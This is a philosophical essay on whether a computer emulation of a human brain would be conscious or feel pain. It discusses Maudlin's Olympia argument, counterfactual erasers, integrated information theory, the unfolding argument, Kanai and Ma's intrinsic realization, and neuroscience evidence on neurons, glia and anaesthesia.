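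He builds the second machine, Olympia, in stages:

1. Arrange the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. If she visits one more than once, put an extra trough in each later place and join them with pipes, so that they always hold the same water level.
2. Replace Klara with a simple arm that travels along the row, filling and emptying troughs exactly as she would have done. The arm doesn't respond to what is in the troughs, so it isn't yet running the program.
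3. At each trough, add a copy of Klara, frozen in the state she would have reached by that point. A small block of wood jams its gears.
4. Connect each block by a chain to a float in the trough. If the water level ever differs from the expected one, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over from the arm.

Given any data, Olympia now does what Klara would do, so by the usual standard it runs the program. But when Olympia runs the program on the original data, no float moves, every copy of Klara stays still, and only the arm does any significant work.

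The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the necessity claim implies that the arm alone does not. But the activity claim implies that the two must have the same experience, because the physical activity is the same with or without the frozen machines.

Maudlin sharpens this by imagining a thin piece of metal hung between the gears of each frozen copy, touching nothing. If a float now released a copy, the metal would jam it, so Olympia no longer runs the program. She should therefore lose her toothache, although nothing ever touches the metal. Her toothache should also stop if the chains slowly rust until they are too weak to pull out the blocks, although the chains are never pulled.

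Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the objection that the activity isn't the same because what would have happened under other conditions is different. If you remove pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons. Removing them would have changed its path after a different launch, but this makes no difference to what the ball actually does.

The problem also arises for ordinary brains. Maudlin imagines that scientists record every neuron in someone's brain on two occasions, and the recordings match exactly. The scientists would conclude that the person had the same experience both times. But if a connection that carried no signal on either occasion had broken in between, the brain would now respond differently to some other input. A computationalist therefore can't simply conclude that the two experiences were the same.

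### Whether Olympia runs the program

Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument only in a note, where he says that conditionals about what would happen are part of computational organization, and that the argument needs a full treatment of its own. In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Valerie Hardcastle responds that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the computations a machine actually performs.

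In 1991, Eric Barnes appealed to the causal history of a machine's activity. In an ordinary computer, the stored data help cause each step. Olympia's arm would make the same movement whatever was in the trough, unless something else stopped it. If computing requires the data to help cause each step, then Olympia isn't computing during the run, although it contains machines that could compute.

In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) argues that the activity of computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. A computer therefore doesn't need the extra structure. His argument appeals to dispositions, such as fragility. A glass in a padded box is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if you dropped the box, because fragility depends on the glass itself. Similarly, part of a computer could keep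 its disposition to respond to other data even if something nearby would have interfered with the response.

Both replies explain how real computers differ from Olympia. Suppose a circuit in the emulation updates a membrane voltage from −70 to −69.8 millivolts because the current is 200 picoamps. That circuit would have given −69.7 if the current had been 300. The same active parts determine what happens and what would have happened, whereas Maudlin had to fill Olympia with idle machinery to separate the two. Chalmers's suggested requirement that the same mechanism carry out a step every time would also exclude Olympia, since an arm carries it out on one run and clockwork on another.

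However, these replies give up part of Chalmers's definition, which requires a system to follow every rule in the program, including rules for parts that do nothing in a given run. The functionalist would have to say that only the dispositions of the active parts matter to an experience while it lasts. That deals with Maudlin's broken connection, at least if the neurons that fired keep their own dispositions. But someone still has to specify which parts and dispositions count, because the program alone doesn't.

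### Deleting the unused branches

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) uses a more ordinary machine than Olympia. It starts with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks through three positions unless someone applies a brake. Each position has two possible successors, depending on the brake. But if we know that the brake stays off, the wheel goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and we could match this sequence to the changing states of a car's milometer.

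He then imagines a robot, R1, which runs a program with a brain's functional organization and looks at a red square. At every point where the program could have branched, engineers delete a branch that it doesn't take. They do this one branch at a time until they reach R2, which can only go through one sequence. Both robots say that they see red. Bishop argues:

1. If R1 has a vivid experience of red and R2 has none, the experience must change somewhere in the series.
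2. Neighbouring robots differ only in a branch that neither of them uses.
3. An unused branch can't affect what a robot experiences.
4. So R1 and R2 have the same experience.
5. R2 only goes through a fixed sequence of states, and any ordinary physical system goes through the same sequence under Putnam's mapping.
6. So if R1 is conscious, everything is.

This argument resembles the fading qualia argument, but Chalmers objected that replacing neurons preserves the brain's organization, whereas these deletions destroy it and leave R2 like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers that insensitivity to the world can't matter in itself. If R1's camera broke so that its image memory always showed a red square, R1 would be insensitive too, but its program and data would be the same as before, and so would its experience.

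That answer seems to miss the point of the objection. With a broken camera, R1's program would still respond to a change in the image memory, and R2's would not. R2 being wrong about its experience is also less strange than Joe, the patient at the basketball game, being wrong about his, because Joe can still reason about what he sees and R2 can only produce one sentence.

Premise 3 remains hard to deny, since it is Maudlin's activity claim in another form. But a person can accept it and still reject step 5. In R2, each state produces the next through the same mechanism that was active in R1. Someone who thinks experience depends on how the active parts affect one another can therefore say that R2 is conscious and a rock is not. They would have to give up the idea that the sequence of computational states is enough for consciousness.

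### Replaying a brain

A brain could go through the same firing pattern without its neurons causing it. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then change the brain in three steps:

1. An electrode in each neuron forces it to repeat its recorded activity, overriding signals from other neurons. The woman presses the button again.
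2. A light-controlled switch blocks all the synapses in the brain. The neurons can no longer affect one another, but the electrodes make them fire exactly as before.
3. Surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive, and replay the recording into both pieces. More cuts would eventually scatter the neurons around the world.

If she sees green in the first step, it is hard to say why she should stop in the second. The electrodes were already overriding the synapses, so blocking the synapses doesn't change when any neuron fires. If she still sees green, it is hard to say why the distance between neurons should matter, so scattered neurons could have an experience too. If she doesn't see green in the first step, the firing of her neurons isn't enough to produce the experience.

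A functionalist can object at the first step. Maudlin makes this point about an earlier story by Arnold Zuboff, in which devices stimulate neurons that no longer have any connections. In a normal brain, neuron B might not have fired if neuron A hadn't. Once a device makes B fire, B would fire even if A didn't, so the brain isn't running its program. This answer is consistent with the activity claim because the physical activity has changed too, with current from electrodes replacing signals from other neurons.

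Gidon and colleagues ask why replay should fail to produce consciousness when it would work for other organs. If a device replayed the recorded activity of each heart muscle cell, the heart would still pump blood, even if its cells no longer affected one another. A functionalist could reply that pumping is something the heart does to blood, whereas seeing green depends on how neurons affect one another. Anyone who thinks neural firing alone produces experience can't give this reply.

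### A device that does nothing

The same three researchers later developed a version that makes the functionalist's answer harder to defend. In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025), they simulated a small network with two input nodes and five neurons. Green light activated both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the response to green and replayed it with a simulated voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current only if the two differ.

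When the researchers showed the network red light, the clamps supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green light, the voltages already matched the recording, so the clamps injected nothing and the neurons affected one another just as they would have without the clamps. The clamps removed only the network's ability to respond differently to another colour, so the researchers call the device a "counterfactual eraser".

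They conclude that a computational functionalist has to say that a device can alter or abolish an experience by doing nothing. The simulation shows that the device would work as described, but it doesn't test that conclusion, since nobody has to believe that five simulated neurons see green. The problem is clearest for a deterministic simulation, because in a living brain the clamps would also have to cancel random noise, so they would always be doing something.

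A functionalist could use the padded glass again. The neurons are still disposed to respond to one another, and the clamps would only stop them from doing so. Gidon and colleagues argue that the device is part of the system, because with it in place the network can't reach most of its states. But an onlooker isn't usually part of what he watches just because he would have intervened. They themselves mention Harry Frankfurt's 1969 case of a man who decides to do something wrong, unaware that a device in his brain would have made him do it if he hadn't decided to. Frankfurt thought the man was responsible, because the device played no part in what he did.

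### Which claim to give up

| View | What it gives up | What it has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism with Chalmers's full definition | Activity | Parts that do nothing can decide whether there is pain |
| Functionalism about active parts, in the spirit of Barnes and Klein | The requirement that a system follow every rule during a run | Facts about how a machine works matter as well as its program |
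| Maudlin's view | Sufficiency | Something besides the program matters, perhaps the active causal connections |
| The view that any matching sequence of states is enough | Necessity | Recordings, and perhaps rocks, have experiences |
| Biological naturalism | Sufficiency | Some feature of living tissue matters, and someone has to identify it |

Integrated information theory is also inconsistent with the activity claim, because it makes consciousness depend on what a system could do. For a computational functionalist, the second row seems to require the smallest change in view. Pain still depends on organization, but that organization is partly a matter of how the hardware works.

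### The emulation and its recording

An emulation of the woman on an ordinary computer passes the test that the rock fails. If the technicians had pinched its simulated hand harder, the numbers representing its neurons would have changed as her neurons would have, and it might have shouted. So it runs the program, subject to the difficulty about virtual memory. As Chalmers says of his account in general, this doesn't settle whether running the program is enough for pain.

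Now suppose the technicians save every number in the emulation's memory at every step, and later copy the numbers back into memory in order. The same values appear, and the speaker plays "ow". But if someone changed the current in one simulated neuron, the next voltage would still come from the file. The playback doesn't run the program, so a computational functionalist has no reason to think it feels pain. The activity claim doesn't imply that it feels pain either, because the processor is now copying numbers instead of adding them.

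A mixed case, in which the processor redoes every calculation, compares each result with the file, and replaces any that differ, is harder. If the emulation is deterministic and starts from the same state with the same inputs, the processor never replaces anything. On Chalmers's full definition, the system may feel nothing, because as a whole it can no longer produce results that differ from the file. If only the active parts matter, the emulation should feel whatever it felt before, because the calculations still produce one another and the comparison changes nothing.

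The technicians could also run the emulation twice. Even if they already know what it will say the second time, it runs the program again rather than merely replaying the first run, because it would still respond differently to a harder pinch. By Maudlin's sufficiency claim, any machine has the experience while it performs the computation, so if the first run causes pain, the second causes pain again.

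Before the second run, however, someone might delete a few simulated connections that carried no signal during the first run but would have if the pinch had been harder. Every neuron would still go through the same values, and the emulation would still say "ow" at the same moment. A functionalist who insists on the full definition can't rule out that only the first pinch hurt.

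## Whether a digital computer shares the brain's causal structure

Even if an ordinary computer really runs the emulation, it works very differently from the woman's brain. Her neurons average more than a thousand connections each, and they all work at the same time. In the computer, every influence between simulated neurons passes through a processor, just as every influence passed through the single agent in Chalmers's example. Some neuroscientists think that nobody would feel the pinch in a machine like this.

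### Integrated information theory

Their reason is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed. IIT starts from the properties of experience and turns each into a requirement on physical systems. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, list five properties that they think every experience has: it exists for its own subject, is specific, is unified, has definite borders, and has a structure. Unity, for example, becomes the requirement that a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, so that any division into separate groups would change how the system works.

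Phi (φ) measures how far a system meets this requirement. To find it, one considers every way of cutting the system into parts and measures how much each cut weakens the system's influence on its own states. Phi is the loss from the least damaging cut. Suppose that two switches each copy the other's last position. Cutting either link changes what one of them would do, so the pair has some phi. But if the second switch copies the first and the first does not respond to the second, cutting the second's influence on the first changes nothing, so phi is zero. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains, this means that only systems with feedback loops can be conscious.

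A set of parts with more phi than any set that overlaps it is called a complex, and only complexes are conscious. This rule, known as exclusion, prevents the woman's brain from containing an extra subject made up of all her neurons except one. Whether a unit is a neuron or a group of neurons, and how long a time step lasts, depends on which choice gives the most phi. A second quantity, capital Φ, adds up the causal structure inside a complex and is supposed to measure how much consciousness it has.

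A pain may be unified, but it doesn't obviously follow that the physical system that produces it must be a whole in this mathematical sense. A story can be coherent even if it is printed on separate sheets. Supporters of IIT would answer that the story is coherent only for a reader, whereas an experience has to be unified for itself.

### A computer with 117 parts

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to a computer small enough to analyse, which simulates a target system of four on/off units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 such units. Some hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and others store the target's rules as a program. A selecting circuit called a multiplexer uses the program and the current state to work out the next state, and a clock determines when the computer writes it into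 memory. The simulated units then go through the same sequence of states as the target forever.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates needed for one step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| φ of the whole system | Above zero | Zero |
| Complexes | One, with a high Φ for its size | 24 small ones, each with a Φ of 6 or less |

The 24 fragments include pieces of the computer such as its clock, and their structure is unrelated to the target's. When the researchers chose a different target, which updated each cell in a row based on its neighbours, its causal structure was very different from the first target's, but the computer's stayed simple and much the same. Marshall and colleagues report that treating groups of the computer's units as single larger units didn't reproduce the target's structure either.

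According to IIT, four logic gates can have a trace of experience while a computer that simulates them perfectly has none as a whole. Many people would count this against the theory, though its supporters accept such results. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives an example that doesn't involve a computer. Three tiny machines count coins equally well, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and another 3.64. The third has no feedback from its later parts to its first, so it splits into two small complexes.

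These calculations show what IIT implies but don't test whether it is true. They also can't be repeated for a real computer, because there are too many ways to divide it. Even 117 units can be split into two groups in about 8 × 10³⁴ ways, and Findlay and colleagues relied on shortcuts that their computer's simple design allowed. They argue that any larger computer of this kind would also send its signals through a few central bottlenecks, and so would also break up into fragments. This seems plausible if IIT is true. But they say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate all our neurons without having our experiences.

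Tononi and Christof Koch had already reached this conclusion in *Consciousness* (2014). One of their arguments, that a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer, makes the same point as Searle's storm. Their better argument is about the physical computer, which they agree is as real as a brain. Each component in a digital circuit is connected to only a few others, so they suspected that the machine would break up into many small complexes. As Murray Shanahan points out in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), this would be true whatever program the computer ran, including a flawless simulation of a human brain. The technicians therefore couldn't make the emulation conscious by copying the woman in finer detail, even down to single atoms.

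*Only what exists can cause* (2022) argues that only conscious wholes exist in their own right and that only such things can truly be causes. On this view, the computer as a whole is "ontological dust", which is useful to us but does not exist for itself. No conscious subject would therefore be speaking when the emulation said "ow".

### The unfolding argument

If a theory implies that two systems with identical behaviour differ in consciousness, it is hard to see how anyone could check that difference. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use this problem to argue against IIT and every other theory that identifies consciousness with a certain causal structure.

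The argument relies on a fact about networks. A recurrent network is one with feedback loops, and over any fixed period we can replace it with a feedforward network, in which signals only travel one way. To do this, we make a fresh copy of every unit for each time step and let each layer of copies drive the next. For a brain with 86 billion neurons and steps of a millisecond, one second would take 86 trillion units. The unfolded network is enormous, but it gives the same outputs as the original for every possible input. The argument then goes:

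1. Experiments on consciousness depend on what subjects do, including what they report.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that would do and report the same things.
3. According to IIT, the recurrent network can be conscious and the feedforward one can't.
4. If we believe the feedforward network's reports of experience, IIT is false.
5. If we don't believe them, no experiment of this kind could show that IIT is right about the difference.
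6. So IIT is either false or unscientific.

In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), Jake Hanson and Sara Walker produce such a pair without unfolding. They design two circuits to run a tollbooth. Both step through the same eight internal states and respond to the same inputs, and they differ only in the pattern of bits that stands for each state. The circuit with randomly chosen patterns has feedback and a Φ above zero, while the one with carefully chosen patterns sends information in only one direction and has a Φ of zero. This is awkward for IIT because the two circuits have the same functional states as well as the same behaviour.

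IIT's defenders object to the way the argument treats reports. As *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains, they say healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience and find them generally reliable, so these reports can be used to test the theory in humans. Nobody has done the same check for the unfolded network, so its reports lack this support.

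Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that IIT rules out this appeal. If the same reports can occur with any experience or none, experience has no effect on them, and we have no reason to trust them. But IIT's five properties of experience come from such reports, so accepting IIT undermines the reasons for accepting it. This is close to the paradox of phenomenal judgment. Tononi can answer, as Chalmers did, that he has the experience and an unfolded copy of him doesn't, but that doesn't tell anyone else which causal structure is responsible for the experience.

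The argument also helps functionalists less than it first appears to. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that many theories based on function fail the same demand for falsifiability. A functionalist who thinks the emulation feels pain but a giant lookup table doesn't is also claiming a difference that no report could reveal. Only someone who thinks behaviour is all that matters avoids the problem completely.

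IIT is therefore in a weaker position than its precise calculations suggest. Scientists can still test it against other theories in people, by measuring their brains and listening to their reports, but nobody can check its answer when it is extended to a computer. Marshall and colleagues accept that our confidence in extending it this way depends on how well the theory does in humans.

### What an emulation would have to preserve

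Ma and Kanai, who answered Lerchner by separating labels from causes, also try to specify when an emulation would share a brain's organization. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) distinguishes four relations that people often confuse when they say a simulation isn't the real thing.

| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| External simulation | Someone interprets the machine's states as standing for the target's states, as in a climate model |
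| Implementation | The machine's states match those of a computation and change as they should for every relevant input and disturbance |
| Intrinsic realization | The machine implements the computation, and the matching states are distinctions that make a difference to how the machine itself works |
| Duplication | The machine also has the target's relevant physical makeup |

They think that consciousness requires intrinsic realization. External simulation is not enough, because it depends on an interpreter. Implementation is not enough either, because an observer might find a clever code under which a machine's states follow the right rules, even though the code's groupings of states play no role in how the machine works. Duplication is more than necessary if organization is what matters. They use the requirement of intrinsic realization to exclude mappings like Putnam's. They also require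 the relevant parts to be active during the run, which excludes Olympia's idle machinery.

They use a system of two variables, x and y, to illustrate the difference that internal workings make. Each variable is 0 or 1. At every step, x takes y's old value. The new value of y is x XOR the input, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is x. Suppose x starts at 0, y starts at 1, and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. The last column shows what happens if someone first sets y to 0.

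| Step | Input | x, y | x, y after setting y to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | None | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The outputs are 0, 1, 1, 1 in the first case and 0, 0, 1, 0 in the second. Three machines could produce the first sequence, and they would also produce the same outputs as each other for any other inputs over these steps.

The recurrent machine has one memory register for x and one for y, and overwrites them at each step. The unfolded circuit has separate components for y at step 0, y at step 1 and so on, and never reuses them. The table lists the right output for each possible history of inputs, which takes 15 entries for histories of up to three inputs.

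| Machine | To set y to 0 at the start | To hold y at 0 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine | Change one register; the outputs become 0, 0, 1, 0 | Hold the same register; the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Unfolded circuit | Change one component; the outputs become 0, 0, 1, 0 | Hold three components, one for each step; the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Table | There is no y to change; getting the right outputs would mean rewriting 10 of the 15 entries | There is no y to hold |

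Changing y once, at step 0, distinguishes the table from the recurrent machine and the unfolded circuit, because only those two have something that plays the role of y at that step. Trying to hold y fixed distinguishes the two from each other, because only the recurrent machine has a single part that is y at every step. Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolding argument shows that the two have the same behaviour, but not that they have the same organization.

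This only partly answers Doerig and colleagues. An engineer can test which machine has a lasting part for y, but the test doesn't show whether having one matters for experience. Kanai and Ma leave that question open. It is also hard to see why a pain should depend on whether the same component carries a value from one moment to the next, if the values affect one another in the same way.

Kanai and Ma's main result rests on two assumptions. The first is that some property, such as being in pain, depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organization. The second is that there is a one-to-one translation between the emulation's organization and the woman's, covering their states, their inputs, the ways one could interfere with their parts, and everything that would happen as a result. If both hold, the emulation has the property if and only if she does. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows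 almost immediately from the definitions. The result is useful because critics must then specify what the emulation lacks, rather than just call it a simulation.

Another version of the argument covers imperfect copies. If changing the organization by a small amount changes experience by at most L times that amount, then an emulation whose organization is within ε of a person's has experiences within Lε of that person's. This would reassure anyone worried about rounding errors, but nobody knows the value of L, and there is no agreed way to measure differences in organization or experience.

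The result doesn't establish that consciousness depends on organization, or that any existing computer has the organization of a brain. Kanai and Ma's mathematics covers only deterministic systems that have finitely many states and change in discrete steps, so it doesn't strictly apply to a noisy brain. They also have no method for finding the relevant organization in an arbitrary system. IIT does have one, which is an advantage even for people who doubt that IIT gives the right answers.

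### Causal structure in software

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a simulation has no causal structure because it is virtual and can't exist by itself. This doesn't seem to follow, because the bits in the emulation's memory are physical and have effects regardless of how anyone interprets them.

A better objection from IIT's supporters is that these effects all go through the processor. The effects are still real, just as two people talking by telephone each affect what the other says even though every word goes through an exchange. But under IIT the parts must also form a single whole that any division would disrupt, and a system can fail this test even if all the influences within it are real.

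Kanai and Ma reply that IIT's supporters decide too early what a computer's parts are, usually starting with its hardware components, a choice imposed from outside. The machine's own units might be combinations of components, such as a weighted sum of several voltages, and software might be integrated when described in those units. This criticism is only partly fair, because IIT already allows for larger units. But it requires each of them to be integrated too, and in the small computer the units that qualify don't correspond to the simulated P, Q, R and S. Nobody has shown that Kanai and Ma's less usual combinations would correspond any better.

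Kanai and Ma also question exclusion, IIT's rule that consciousness exists only at the scale with the most phi. Under this rule, the simulated brain can't be conscious if fragments of the computer running it have more phi than it does. Kanai and Ma think a system could be conscious at several scales at once, and they accept that the case for a conscious simulation may depend on this. Both views have odd consequences. If exclusion is true, whether the emulation is in pain could depend on how strongly a few transistors affect one another. If it is false, the woman's brain might support several experiences at once, at different scales, when she pinches her hand.

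Whether causal structure in software is enough for consciousness depends on whether it matters how the hardware physically produces that structure. Calculations from integrated information theory (IIT) can't be used to settle this, because they are based on the theory's assumption that it does matter.

### Changing the hardware

Under IIT, whether a machine is conscious depends on how it is wired, so a differently wired computer could give a different result. Neuromorphic computers imitate the layout of a nervous system. Their circuits work in parallel and send signals when something happens, as neurons do when they fire, instead of routing everything through a central processor. Marshall and colleagues plan to model such a computer simulating a small target system, then calculate the computer's causal structure. They say the computer could have little structure, a rich structure unrelated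 to the target's, or a rich structure that resembles it. The lack of bottlenecks should favour integration, but it also removes the shortcuts that made the earlier calculation manageable. The team also wants to add some randomness to the machine, because IIT requires a system to have real alternatives to its current state.

*What we are is more than what we do* states that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are. This claim separates IIT from biological naturalism.

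Suppose the technicians run the woman's emulation on a neuromorphic machine with the right structure, move it to an ordinary computer in the middle of a headache, and then move it back. According to IIT, the headache stops at the first move and returns at the second, although the emulation complains of the same steady ache throughout. This resembles Chalmers's dancing qualia, but it is less of a problem for IIT because, on that theory, there is no subject who could be wrong about the headache while the program runs on the ordinary computer. The only mistake is the emulation's later memory of having been in pain during that time.

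The example also shows why objections to computation and objections to digital hardware need different answers. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm, or its physical implementation. It also sorts them by strength. Some count against computational functionalism without ruling out a conscious digital machine, others imply that such a machine would be very hard to build, and the strongest imply that it is impossible. The table applies these distinctions to four cases.

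| Objection | Where the problem lies | Does it reject computational functionalism? | Does it count against digital computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness needs an ability that no Turing machine has | Inputs and outputs | Yes, if computation means what a Turing machine does | Yes |
| Running the required computation is too demanding | Inputs and outputs | No | Yes, in practice |
| The required processing is analog | Algorithm | Not if analog processing counts as computation | Yes |
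| Consciousness depends on physical causal structure, as in IIT | Implementation | Yes | Yes for conventional ones; other designs remain open |

A computational functionalist who thinks the brain's computation is essentially analog can deny that any digital emulation feels pain. Someone who rejects computational functionalism can still think that a digital machine with the right physical layout would feel pain. Engineers could try to satisfy a supporter of integrated information theory (IIT) by running the same program on a machine with different wiring. This wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks pain depends on the chemistry of living cells, because new wiring wouldn't supply that chemistry.

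## Evidence from neuroscience and from brain simulations already built

Some critics think pain depends on the chemistry of living cells. That is a claim about biology, so neuroscience might seem able to settle it. Neuroscientists can find out which features of a brain change when experience changes, and therefore which features a simulation would have to reproduce. For example, in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness*, Sarasso and colleagues (2015) gave 18 volunteers enough propofol, xenon or ketamine to stop them responding. They then stimulated each person's cortex with a magnetic pulse and measured the complexity of the electrical response. The response was simple under propofol and xenon, and those volunteers had nothing to report when they woke up. It was much more complex under ketamine, as in someone awake, and those volunteers reported vivid dreams.

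So the complexity of the response seems to track experience better than outward behaviour does. An accurate emulation of the woman with the pinched hand would respond to a simulated pulse in the same complex way. But all 18 volunteers had brains made of living cells, so the experiment can't show whether complex activity is enough for experience or must take place in living cells.

Most biological evidence is ambiguous in this way. If scientists discover that some feature of the brain affects experience, a functionalist will add it to the simulation, while a biological naturalist may say that the machine needs the physical feature itself. To decide between them, someone would have to change the material while preserving everything it does, and then detect a change in experience. But as in Chalmers's replacement cases, subjects would give the same reports whether or not their experience had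 changed.

### How much one neuron does

In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how far real neurons might be from this. They fed random signals to more than a thousand synapses on a detailed computer model of a rat's cortical neuron, then trained artificial neural networks to predict from the same signals when it would fire, to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When they removed NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Current through these receptors depends on the local voltage as well as on the transmitter, so nearby inputs on the same branch of the cell can strengthen one another.

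Human neurons seem even harder to predict. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth tested predicted the behavior of a model human neuron less accurately than that of a model rat neuron. It attributes the difference to the human cell's larger, more complex branches and steeper NMDA responses.

These results mean that an emulation can't treat neurons as simple switches, but they give no reason to think it needs real neurons. If anything, they slightly favour functionalism, because the artificial network has no membrane or receptors and still predicts when the neuron fires. But that neuron was a computer model, so the experiment couldn't reveal anything living neurons do that the model leaves out. The network also matches only the neuron's inputs and outputs, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it simulates the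 neuron without emulating it.

### Glia, electric fields and drugs

The brain also contains roughly as many glial cells as neurons. These cells can influence behaviour, although researchers long regarded them as mere support. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. Each failed attempt raised the calcium level in certain glial cells, and eventually the fish stopped trying for a while. When the researchers disabled those cells, the fish kept struggling, and when they activated the cells artificially, the fish stopped swimming. A simulation would have to include glia to reproduce this behaviour, though tracking their calcium might be enough.

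Neurons can also affect one another without synapses, through the weak electric fields they produce. Chiang, Shivacharan and colleagues (2019), in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice*, cut slices of mouse hippocampus in two and found that slow waves of activity could still cross the cut if the pieces were close together. A model that included only synaptic connections wouldn't predict this, but modelers can add the known equations for electric fields. The finding might matter more to supporters of integrated information theory, because an ordinary computer would calculate the field without having such a field link its simulated neurons.

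Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the tissue and alter the responses of many other cells. One of these, nitric oxide, is a gas that passes through cell membranes. A simulation can represent its concentration at each point. Replacing neurons with chips would be harder, because each chip would need to release real nitric oxide and respond to it for as long as it had living neighbours. Facts like this support the view that only neurons and similar cells can do everything a neuron does. They are less of a problem for a complete emulation, because it has no living cells to interact with.

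Anaesthetics are chemicals that can abolish experience within a minute, and they also change how neurons affect one another. Propofol, for instance, strengthens the effect of the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. If the technicians changed the corresponding numbers in the emulation, it too would stop responding. The biological naturalist and the functionalist can both explain why propofol works, so its effect doesn't favour either view of the importance of chemistry.

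### Penrose and what no program could compute

Adding detail wouldn't help if the brain did something that no program could compute, as Roger Penrose believes. His argument, which develops one by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, begins with mathematics:

1. Suppose that a program F produces every arithmetical truth that human mathematicians can establish.
2. If F is consistent, Gödel's theorem provides a true sentence G that F can't produce.
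3. Mathematicians can see that G is true.
4. So F doesn't produce everything that they can establish.

Most logicians and philosophers who have written about the argument reject step 3. Gödel's theorem shows that G is true if F is consistent, but F may be able to prove that conditional as well. To conclude that G is true, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent, and a program that captured all human mathematical reasoning might be far too complicated for anyone to check. It might also be inconsistent, since people make mistakes and an emulation would copy them. The argument also concerns mathematical insight, and it isn't clear what it would imply about a pinched hand.

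Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that the non-computable process might occur in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. They think microtubules hold quantum states that collapse because of gravity, and that this collapse produces moments of experience. Tegmark's estimate that such states last no more than 10⁻¹³ seconds is a challenge to their proposal. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002) recalculated the figure as 10 to 100 microseconds, which is at least a hundred million times longer but still shorter than a nerve impulse. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) looked for the faint radiation that the simplest theory of gravitational collapse predicts. They didn't find it, which counts against that theory but not against versions that predict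 no radiation.

Some experiments connect microtubules with anaesthesia. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules and found that they took about 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex of righting themselves under isoflurane. This supports Penrose only weakly, because microtubules also carry materials around the cell and the drug could have acted by affecting that transport. Even if quantum states in microtubules mattered, standard quantum mechanics is computable. Penrose needs the further claim that the collapse is non-computable, and no experiment supports that. If he is right, an accurate emulation of the kind described here is impossible, so the question of what it would feel doesn't arise.

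### Testing two theories against each other

Experiments can also compare general theories of consciousness. The best known tested integrated information theory (IIT) against global neuronal workspace theory. According to workspace theory, we become conscious of information when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, amplifies it and broadcasts it to other regions. The theory describes what the brain does with information, so a functionalist can apply it to machines. According to IIT, an ordinary computer would not be conscious whatever program it ran, including a brain emulation.

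Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results of testing both theories in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Their group, the Cogitate Consortium, included leading supporters of both theories, who agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and facing left, right or forward. The team scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

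| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can one find what the person is seeing? | Best at the back of the brain; adding the front gives no further help | The prefrontal cortex carries it too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted; the second prefrontal response was missing |
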